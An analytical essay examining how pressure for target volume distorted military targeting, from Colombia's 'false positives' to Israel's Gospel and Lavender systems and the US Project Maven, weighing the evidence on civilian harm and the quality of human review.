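Several findings make it hard to explain the pattern without the rewards. In 2002, just before the incentive period, false positives were not rising faster in places with colonels or weak courts. Local levels of conflict did not predict where colonels served. The strongest evidence is that the extra killings under colonels disappeared in 2009, when colonels led more brigades than ever. If the cause had been only that colonels were less experienced or worse at keeping discipline, the extra killings should have continued.

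In the 11th Brigade, for example, General Jorge Salgado replaced Colonel Peña, investigated the kills Peña's men had reported, and dismissed Borja. The brigade's reported kills then fell from 181 a year to 60.

Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless write that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects". Colonels were not assigned at random, and the result for them is fragile. It shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the economists don't adjust for local conditions, and it falls by 30 to 50 per cent when they let each municipality follow its own trend. Colonels led fewer than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison relies mainly on the next four years.

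The data have gaps too. CINEP recorded where a killing took place but not always which brigade was responsible, and the study's 1,181 deaths are less than a fifth of the tribunal's 6,402. This undercount could bias the results only if it changed over time, for example if local priests and journalists became more alert to the murders in some places than in others. The result for courts is more reliable because it holds up in nearly all these checks. The study makes a good case that rewards increased the murders, and a weaker one that colonels responded to the rewards more than generals did.

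The tribunal named ten generals, which is consistent with the study. Most of them held posts above the brigades, so they could have applied the pressure that colonels responded to.

### Whether the rewards improved security

Guerrilla attacks fell by two thirds nationwide during the incentive period, as Uribe's defenders can fairly point out. If the rewards had caused the decline, attacks should have fallen most where commanders had the most to gain from kills, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no such difference for either guerrilla or paramilitary attacks. Government forces were also about four percentage points less likely to mount an attack in a given year where colonels led all the brigades than where generals did, so the rewards may have drawn effort away from fighting the guerrillas.

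The estimates show only that the economists could not detect a benefit in these places. They are too imprecise to support the suggestion in the study's conclusion that attacks may even have increased there. Where colonels commanded, complaints against judicial staff also rose as a share of all complaints. That would fit officers obstructing the courts, but some versions of the analysis show the places already diverging in 2002.

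### After the rewards ended

In 2008 it emerged that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government rewrote the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors. False-positive incidents fell by about 95 per cent. The rewards shrank just as the risk of punishment grew, so it is impossible to tell from this fall which mattered more. Deaths of real fighters also fell, by nearly four fifths, yet guerrilla attacks continued to decline, while paramilitary attacks rose.

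The army returned to numerical goals a decade later. In May 2019 the *New York Times* reported that its commander, General Nicacio Martínez, had ordered troops to double the number of fighters and criminals they killed, captured or induced to surrender. Senior officers had to sign written pledges. They were also told not to demand perfection and to launch operations on information that was 60 to 70 per cent credible. If information rated 65 per cent credible was right 65 per cent of the time, 35 per cent of the operations based on it would rest on false information. Officers told the newspaper that they feared a return to the earlier killings. The army withdrew the orders after the report, too soon to allow a comparison like the one for 2003–2008.

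### Soldiers in the field and analysts at a desk

The Colombian soldiers murdered people they knew were not guerrillas. An analyst who pads a target list does nothing comparable, and may believe that every entry is useful. The soldiers also supplied both the body and the report, usually with no independent witness, and the main outside check was a criminal investigation after the killing. A targeting cell only nominates targets, and other people review the nominations before anyone attacks.

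Distance and review do not remove the risk. Faking a combat kill required several people to take part in a murder and keep it secret, whereas someone can nominate a marginal warehouse without lying or breaking the law. For a targeting cell, α would be the chance that a worthless nomination passes validation. Where reviewers reject nearly all such nominations, a reward for volume would mostly waste their time. It would do more damage in a headquarters like the one NATO's officers described from the Kosovo campaign, where reviewers had no clear objectives to check targets against. Because the Colombian study measured murders rather than nominations, its figures cannot be used to estimate the size of that damage.

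## Israel and the United States automate target production, 2006 to 2023

Whereas the Colombian army wanted more kills, the Israeli and US armed forces set out between 2006 and 2023 to increase the number of targets their analysts could research and propose. Both believed they had too few targets and turned to software to find more.

### Israel runs out of targets

In July 2006 Israel went to war with Hezbollah, the armed movement that dominated southern Lebanon. By Israeli accounts, aircraft near the start of the war destroyed dozens of launchers for longer-range rockets in about half an hour, because intelligence officers had spent years finding them. Within days the air force had struck most of the targets on its prepared list, but the war lasted 34 days. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets at northern Israel and was still firing at the end.

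Israeli officers drew different lessons from this. Some thought the target bank had been too small. Others thought bombing prepared targets could not stop the rockets, so a longer list would have changed little. The army's investments over the next 15 years mostly followed the first view.

The air force ran short of targets again in the 50-day Gaza war of 2014. The Jerusalem Post, whose reporter visited the target bank's headquarters in 2023, says the shortages recurred because aircraft hit most of the high-quality targets in the first days, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad moved people and weapons out of their known hiding places. New targets appeared, mainly rocket crews who revealed their positions by firing, but finding a commander's new hiding place took fresh intelligence.

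During the 11 days of fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Israeli commentators again wrote that the target bank was running low. Yet Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff at the time, later cited the same operation as evidence that the army could produce targets faster than it attacked them. Both accounts could be true if the prepared, high-value targets were running out while analysts were adding many lesser ones.

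### The targets directorate and the Gospel

In 2019 Israel created a targets directorate to build up a bank of targets before a war and replenish it during one. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. The Jerusalem Post reports that target researchers had previously worked in many places, and that some were reluctant to share what they knew. An air force officer might take down a target's details over a special telephone and type them into a separate system. Two hundred targeting soldiers worked at one site by 2023 and sent most information electronically. Some of the later increase in output therefore came from better organisation, not artificial intelligence.

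The directorate's best-known software is Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". Press reports say it automatically proposes militants' locations as targets and estimates how many civilians a strike would kill. An analyst confirms the proposal, and a commander accepts or rejects it. The army says the goal is a complete match between the system's recommendation and an analyst's own.

RUSI doubts that the Gospel can do this much. To do so, the software would have to accept many kinds of data, judge how reliable each item was and assemble a usable target file, which would put it far ahead of other known military systems. RUSI thinks the software more likely finds patterns and flags places for closer review, while people create the targets. It adds that serious cross-checking by several analysts would use up some of the time the software saved. The army has published too little to settle the question,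 but even the smaller role would speed up target production.

### Fifty a year and a hundred a day

Kochavi gave the most widely quoted figures in an interview with the Israeli news site Ynet in June 2023, after he had left the army. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In May 2021, he said, the new directorate produced 100 a day, and Israeli forces attacked half of them.

Kochavi's figures amount to a 730-fold increase in the daily rate, but he was comparing ordinary years with 11 days of war. In wartime, rocket crews expose themselves, commanders move and surveillance concentrates on Gaza, so analysts would have found targets faster even with the old methods. A fair test would compare May 2021 with the wartime rate in 2014, which he did not give.

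The Jerusalem Post reports a much smaller increase. The unit found and approved 10 targets in 10 days of work before 2019 and around 100 in the same time afterwards. These figures describe its routine weekly work, and they may cover Lebanon as well as Gaza, which would help explain why the old rate is about seven times Kochavi's. The tenfold rise in routine output is probably the better guide to what the reorganisation and software achieved together.

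The newspaper also reports that "incriminating" a new target, which means connecting the evidence against it, once took 24 hours and now takes three minutes. That step became 480 times faster while output rose tenfold, so other steps must have limited output. Analysts still had to check that the object was at the location listed in the file and that no civilians had moved in.

Neither source measures the value of the extra targets, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the kind of target changed. Previously, nobody would have followed up a vague report that a low-ranking Hamas member could be found near a small green and orange wall, because the chance of finding him was too low to justify the effort. Now the unit could look for him while still searching for senior commanders. One would expect this change when researching targets takes less effort, and it means that the average target is likely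 to matter less, even if the whole list is more useful. The newspaper acknowledges that the change could lead to more errors or lower standards, but understands that the army believes its standards are higher than ever.

Kochavi's statement that forces attacked half the targets is also hard to interpret. Some of the rest may have been saved in the target bank for later. Others may not have been important enough to attack, or attacking them may have put civilians at too much risk. But if forces attacked only 50 of each day's 100 new targets, a shortage of targets was no longer limiting the bombing. Producing 200 a day would have helped only if some of the extra targets were better than those already on the list.

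*The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the name Brigadier General Y.S., makes the argument for automation most directly. The *Guardian* later identified Y.S. as Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He wrote that people could not produce enough targets each day in a war, however many an army assigned to the work. He called this a "human bottleneck" and saw it both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them.

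Searching through data is slow work that a machine may do as well as a person, but approval includes validation, which is supposed to stop some proposals. An army that counts only its output will see every delay at that stage as a loss, whether the reviewer was duplicating someone's work or preventing a mistake.

### Project Maven

The US shortage began earlier in the process. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the scale with a commercial example. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

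In April 2017 the Pentagon announced Project Maven, which would use machine learning to search such material, and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge. The military had no ready stock of labelled pictures of tanks or weapons factories for training the software, so thousands of people labelled images by hand. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

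In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina began adapting Maven, which had been used to analyse video, to direct artillery fire. The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers and software engineers practised the whole sequence from finding a target to firing live rounds at it.

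The result was the Maven Smart System. Like the Igloo White centre in Thailand, it turns sensor data into proposals for people to approve, but it draws on many more kinds of sensor and also helps to arrange the attack. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. Software draws yellow boxes around objects of possible interest, while blue boxes mark friendly forces and places such as schools and hospitals. In the same system, a soldier can pick a detection, send it up for approval, match it to a firing unit and later file the damage assessment.

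In 2022, the corps helped Ukraine find Russian forces. King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, reports that the Ukrainians struck many of the targets found with the corps's help. This is one of his two case studies for the argument that armed forces have used artificial intelligence mainly to process data, not to make weapons autonomous. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the system found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day that year. American officials called what they shared "points of interest". A point of interest comes before a target nomination, because someone still has to decide whether to propose an attack.

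### What Maven's numbers count

Most of the figures that people cite for Maven's value come from the 18th Airborne Corps, through either Manson's reporting for Bloomberg or Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Probasco works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She and her colleagues interviewed people involved in the project and watched an exercise in June 2023.

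| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 80 targets an hour, against 30 without Maven | The most that one officer said he could sign off | How many were correct or worth attacking |
| About 20 people, against more than 2,000 in 2003 | Staff behind a similar level of performance | Image labellers, engineers and the difference between an exercise and a war |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | A goal for targets chosen and dismissed | Whether any unit has reached it |
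| Under 100 targets a day, then 1,000, then 5,000 | Officials' estimates of capacity | How many targets were validated or struck |

The first figure comes from Joey Temple, a targeting officer who had served in Iraq and was at first so sceptical of Maven that he refused a demonstration. Manson reported in February 2024 that Temple could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That allows 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The figure counts approvals by one experienced person at his fastest. Manson described him accepting the algorithm's conclusions one after another, which suggests that he was confirming what the software had detected. Full validation, which includes checking each target against objectives and the law, would take longer.

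Temple's speed is useful only if most of the boxes are right. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast with Manson, reports that soldiers of the corps correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven could fall to 30 per cent in snow or cloud, or when it looked for a new type of object. If these percentages are shares of real tanks recognised, they do not measure false alarms, in which the software marks a lorry as a tank. A false alarm is more dangerous than a missed tank when an officer has 45 seconds. The models have improved since then. Probasco found that even at that time operators switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling.

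The time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq dealt with targets that forces had to strike quickly. Probasco writes that the corps matched its performance with roughly 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She does not define that performance. The corps achieved it in exercises, against practice targets, while the 2003 cell faced an enemy trying to hide. The 20 also exclude the thousands who labelled images and the engineers from at least 21 companies who built the software, some of whom sat beside the soldiers. Their work can serve many cells, so only part of it should be counted alongside the 20.

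Two years later, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) put the comparison more strongly, stating that a team of 20 had done what in 2003 "had required a team of 2,000". Even allowing generously for these problems, the reduction in labour was probably large.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is better designed than most counts of output. Probasco describes it as a hope among Army leaders that firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". A unit that rejected 950 targets and chose 50 would meet the goal as well as one that chose all 1,000, so it gives nobody a reason to approve a bad target, but it does reward speed. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, and a single commander approving all of them would have less than four. The Army Times headline gave the goal as "1,000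 targets per hour", which readers could easily mistake for a rate of attack.

The daily figures changed even more as others repeated them. They come from Manson's 2026 book, in which an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran much of Maven, credited computer vision with a tenfold increase and language models with a further fivefold one. CSIS reports these as increases in targeting speed. GZERO Media (2026) writes that the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, treats this processing capacity as a count of strikes, writing that American forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets a day to hitting 1,000 and then 5,000. That can't be right, since CSIS puts the number struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran at just over 1,000.

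Kurilla judged the developers by what Probasco calls mission achievement, "the efficiency of targeting", rather than by whether they delivered the software on schedule. She recommends the same approach elsewhere, which she describes as holding teams to measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance. This approach makes sense for a software project, because a tool that soldiers can use is better than one that merely meets its deadlines, but for a campaign, efficient targeting is still a measure of performance.

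### Why they wanted more

Advocates of larger target banks and faster systems made four main arguments of varying strength, not all of which supported volume in the same sense.

One was deterrence, since an enemy may decide not to start a war if it believes that Israel can hit thousands of its positions and find more during the fighting. The Jerusalem Post's account of visiting the target bank presents the unit's records as a warning to any enemy, and a Palantir spokesperson told journalists in 2026 that Maven's technology was critical to "deterrence, the avoidance of wars". Deterrence also gives a force a reason to announce its totals, since a secret bank cannot deter anyone, and a large total may deter even if some of the targets do not matter. The bank did not deter Hamas in October 2023, though one failure does not show that it never deterred anyone.

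The second argument was that a long war requires a large target bank, and Israel's experience supports it. An air force that runs out of researched targets after two weeks has to stop, bomb the same places again or improvise, as NATO did over Yugoslavia. By 2023 the Lebanese part of Israel's bank had grown from hundreds of targets to thousands, and officers expected they could double the bank's size during a conflict. American planners were preparing for a war against a large army, which would require far more targets than counter-terrorism had. A large bank is useful in such a war if its targets still matter when aircraft reach them.

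The third argument concerned fleeting opportunities. On 12 May 2021 Israeli forces attacked four senior Hamas men in a short period, including the commander of its Gaza City brigade. The Jerusalem Post suggests that in earlier years the army might have reached two of them and missed the others, because it could not connect reports about their movements and work before the information went out of date. In the United States, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* reports that the time taken to pass on targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to less than a minute. This is mainly an argument for speed, but it also supports volume. Nobody knows in advance which vague lead will locate a commander, so a force that follows 100 leads will find more commanders than one that follows ten.

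The fourth argument bears most directly on Goodhart's law, because it predicts that automation will improve judgement. Cukor said in 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose that one target takes a ten-hour shift, including 18 minutes of analysis, and that software cuts the collecting to 42 minutes. A headquarters could still ask for one target a shift, leaving the analyst more than nine hours to think about it. It could also ask for ten targets a shift, each with the same 18 minutes of analysis as before. A headquarters that judges the analyst by output will ask for ten, and no target will get more thought than it did before the software.

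### Targets in place of a decision

Some Israeli officers and strategists thought the army was solving the wrong problem. Their argument was based on the concept of decision (*hachra'a*), which in Israeli military thought means depriving the enemy of the ability or the will to keep fighting. Decision had traditionally been one of the pillars of Israel's security doctrine, alongside deterrence and early warning.

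In a 2007 study for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, Ron Tira, a reserve officer in the Israeli air force, argued from the 2006 war that firing from a distance could not by itself decide a war against an enemy like Hezbollah. Such fire works best against an army that depends on a few vital parts, such as a central headquarters or a supply system. Hezbollah had organised into small units that could fight and launch rockets without those parts, so Israel could keep destroying targets and still not end the war.

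Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who headed the Dado Center, the army's institute for operational thinking, made a related criticism in the online journal *War on the Rocks* in 2022. He wrote that Israel had come to rely on rounds of precision strikes meant to restore deterrence for a few years, while its enemies learned to absorb the strikes and keep firing. He wanted sensors that would locate launchers as they fired, so that Israel could suppress the rockets and ground forces could defeat the units behind them. Targets would be found in order to change the battle under way, which a list compiled in peacetime often cannot do.

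Kochavi also spoke of decisive victory. His Momentum plan, launched in 2020, was meant to restore the army's ability to win quickly, and a large supply of targets would help it destroy enemy forces faster than they could adapt. He and his critics therefore disagreed about whether enough strikes, delivered fast enough, would defeat the enemy. The evidence before 2023 supported the critics, since Hamas and Hezbollah survived each round of fighting and rearmed, but nobody had yet tried Kochavi's approach on the scale he intended.

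The critics also could not show that counting targets had caused the change. Israeli governments had other reasons to prefer bombing, above all their reluctance to lose soldiers in another long occupation of Gaza or Lebanon. A government that has ruled out a ground war will ask its generals for targets, and the generals may judge themselves by how many they can supply. The count would then result from the strategy, although it could still make the strategy harder to question.

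### Somalia before and after Maven

There is little public evidence about what happened when Maven reached the field. The most direct attempt to measure it is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published on 18 November 2026 by the monitoring group Airwars and the news site the Intercept. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived at the Baledogle air base in Somalia, where the United States had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* uses Airwars' records of strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

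| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives these numbers, except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them. Most of the rise in deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, or 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but that increase is less certain. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

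A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in 2017, before Maven arrived. President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes, civilian deaths or both.

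Informed Comment (2018) reports that General Thomas Waldhauser, the commander of US forces in Africa, told journalists in April 2017 that he would still require near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, even though he no longer had to clear strikes with the White House. If his officers applied that standard strictly, looser rules explain less of the rise in civilian deaths. Amnesty International thought the wider mandate had done harm. According to The Intercept (2019), it linked the mandate to a strike in Somalia on 12 November 2017 that killed three civilian men who had been irrigating fields and had lain down under a tree to sleep. Maven was not yet in Somalia when that strike took place.

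Amnesty counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. The steepest rise came in 2017, and Maven was present for only the last weeks of that year. Shabibi's earlier period therefore combines a quiet year under the old rules with most of a much busier year under the new rules. Comparing the months between the rule change and December 2017 with the months that followed would better separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, although it would leave few strikes to compare.

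Shabibi acknowledges most of this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used artificial intelligence, and he considers it nearly impossible to establish Maven's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He writes that more strikes would be consistent with Maven's goals of finding more targets and speeding up the work. But early versions of the software may have been too weak to make much difference. Manson's book puts the first models' accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, because they had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

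The figures count against the claim that the system reduces harm to civilians, because they show no reduction, although the change in rules could have hidden one. They are not a test of whether counting targets distorted the work, since nobody has reported a quota or a reward for nominations in Somalia.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his account and never published the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected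 a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the men inside as enemies.

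## Gaza from October 2023: pressure for targets and the army's reply

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages to Gaza. Israel went to war with the declared aim of destroying Hamas. The targeting system it had tried out over 11 days in 2021 now had to supply targets for a bombing campaign that lasted months. Intelligence officers soon told journalists that superiors were demanding more targets than anyone could properly check, though the army disputes much of what they said.

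Most of the detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six officers who had served in the war and used artificial intelligence to produce targets. Neither article names the people interviewed.

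### Strikes outran the supply of targets

The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza by 10 November. +972 Magazine compares this total with those from earlier operations, and daily averages can be calculated from its figures.

| Operation in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
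| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The army also published figures on how fast it was finding targets. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, the targets directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and produced an average of about 150 a day. By early November the army had struck more than 12,000. The Times of Israel reports a similar rate for the start of the ground offensive, about 1,200 new targets in roughly a week. At 150 a day, four weeks would add roughly 4,000 targets. The other 8,000 must have come from the pre-war bank, repeat attacks or units outside the directorate.

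Israeli forces were therefore using up targets about three times as fast as the directorate was adding them. Earlier in 2023, according to +972 Magazine, a senior military official in charge of the target bank had said that the army could produce targets faster than it attacked them. Military intelligence had never rehearsed a full-scale war against Hamas, and Ynetnews reports that the scope of the war surprised the directorate. Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War* (2024), a Washington Post investigation, cites two of its more than a dozen interviewees as saying that the bank ran low and that the army refilled it with the Gospel, its software for proposing targets.

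The army's announcements don't show how many separate places it attacked. It announced 2,687 targets for the first five days, but it had also announced 3,600 for the first 100 hours, or just over four days, and both totals accompany the same figure of 6,000 bombs. One of the totals may count aimpoints or repeat attacks.

### Who asked for more

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly pressed the army to bomb more targets. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* (Anzalone, 2025) relays the Israeli columnist Nahum Barnea's account of a meeting on 9 October 2023. In Barnea's account, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Netanyahu that the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the army lacked the intelligence for so many, he replied that he was not interested in targets and that the army should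 take down houses. The exact numbers are uncertain, because Barnea relied on unnamed sources and 1,500 a day is roughly two or three times the rate the army was announcing.

An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described similar pressure lower down. He said that people he did not identify constantly told his unit to bring more targets and "really shouted at us". Another officer said that after 7 October a senior intelligence commander told his subordinates to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. An analyst could meet that demand for a body count in the same way as a demand for more nominations, by finding more people to attack.

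Someone who had worked in the targets directorate told +972 Magazine that the staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, with no time to examine each one in depth. He said the feeling there was that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". No other source comes as close to describing a formal measure of performance.

This testimony is important, but the article does not say when he worked there. Its reporters also spoke to former officers, so he may have been describing the years before the war. He reported what people in the unit believed about how superiors judged them. He did not mention a quota, a ranking or a promotion, all of which soldiers described in Colombia.

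### Lavender's scores and movable threshold

The Gospel mainly proposes buildings, whereas a program called Lavender scores people. According to the officers, analysts gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It learned which characteristics they shared and looked for those in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of phone or address.

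In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed the homes only of senior commanders, a few dozen people whom analysts could investigate one by one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war, so it used Lavender to find them. Four of the officers said the program marked as many as 37,000 people.

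B. said this number kept changing because it depended on the threshold and on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. On days when the unit had too few people with high enough scores, it attacked "at a lower threshold". When the definition was broad, the program flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who in B.'s view posed no real danger to soldiers. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Such people could therefore score highly even if nobody lowered the threshold.

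If B. is right, a shortage of targets led to a lower threshold for who counted as one. Unlike the false reporting in Vietnam, this did not require anyone to invent anything, because each name the unit gained still came with a score and supporting data.

Officers could also influence the number of attacks more directly. Separate programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and sent an alert when they entered their homes. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he considered it a serious decision for someone of his rank.

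The reported 10 per cent error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had correctly identified the Hamas affiliation of 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. With a sample of 300, chance alone could move the result by about three points in either direction, but this is a small problem compared with the figure's other weaknesses.

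The sample measured "affiliation", and the officers disagreed about whom that included. One asked whether it covered a man who had left Hamas or who helped without being paid. The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time, and a lower one would normally produce more mistakes. It did not cover errors in finding the person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. The share of strikes that killed the wrong man could therefore have been well above 10 per cent, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

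### What the human check consisted of

Before the war, according to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it before it entered the target bank.

B. said that for junior militants marked by Lavender, he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man. The reasoning was that these military wings have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the program had made a mistake. The check could not reveal that a man was a civilian. The 20 seconds covered only the person's identity, and an assessment of the expected civilian deaths still followed.

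B. made dozens of these checks a day. Even 90 of them would take only half an hour, so lack of time does not fully explain why they were so short. Another reason he gave was that the staff had come to believe the program was usually right. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A different officer defended the practice because he thought verifying a senior commander was worth an analyst's time but verifying a junior militant was not. He accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people as a result. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that hurried reviews probably resulted from a mixture of excessive trust in software, pressure to produce and approve many targets, and fatigue.

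The Washington Post reported more varied practices. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroboration. These accounts support B.'s description of what happened at times, but not the idea that every analyst worked as he did.

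### How many civilians a strike could kill

The army also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is based on interviews by *The New York Times* with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, within hours of the attack, military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike. Officers could previously risk no more than five civilians, or ten on rare occasions, according to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary of the newspaper's findings. *Dawn* adds that the army removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk in total.

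Two officers independently told +972 Magazine that the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant was 15 or 20. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult when whole families were at home, and that the army later raised it again. Officers said the army had accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when approving strikes on individual senior commanders.

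These limits directly affected the supply of targets. Each file on a house estimated how many civilians an attack would kill, and a general directive released every file whose estimate was at or below a given number. Suppose the target bank holds 1,000 houses, and analysts expect five or fewer civilian deaths in 200 of them and 20 or fewer in 900. Raising the limit from five to 20 then gives the air force 700 more houses to attack without any new intelligence.

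The estimates could be crude. A soldier told The Washington Post that for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit counted the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were still in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. A result of 25 per cent or less produced a green light, which was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. If the unit counted 2,000 people in a district that normally had 10,000, the result was 20 per cent, but one of the buildings could still be full. The phone count also missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

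Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined an army tool that used phone-mast data to monitor evacuation. Its analysis drew partly on army material that had appeared online, apparently by mistake, so the evidence on this tool depends less on anonymous testimony.

### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its fullest answer on its own website, in reply to the *Guardian*. It denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It describes what the journalists call Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own restrictions.

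The army also says in its reply that officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, not by category, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive. Commanders judge this by what they know beforehand, so a bad result does not by itself prove a bad decision. The army adds that Hamas places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools, that most munitions in its own strikes are precision-guided, and that its legal policy did not change during the war. It rejects outright the allegation of a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It later told The Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

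Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support much of this. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) reports their view that the software is used at a very preliminary stage. Its recommendations then go to a "target room", where more senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examine them. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, says they sometimes reject a proposal and send it back. Evidence of how often they did so would be a good test of the checks. Mimran also has reservations about the technology. He told The Washington Post that it had transformed the pace of the work but not, he thought, its quality.

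Elliott, a war crimes researcher and former Australian soldier, thinks the two sides agree on more than they seem to. He believes the army and the two academics correctly describe what the tools are for and how the process should work, while the officers describe how people used the tools under wartime pressure. He points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. A rule that analysts must examine each target does not prove that they did.

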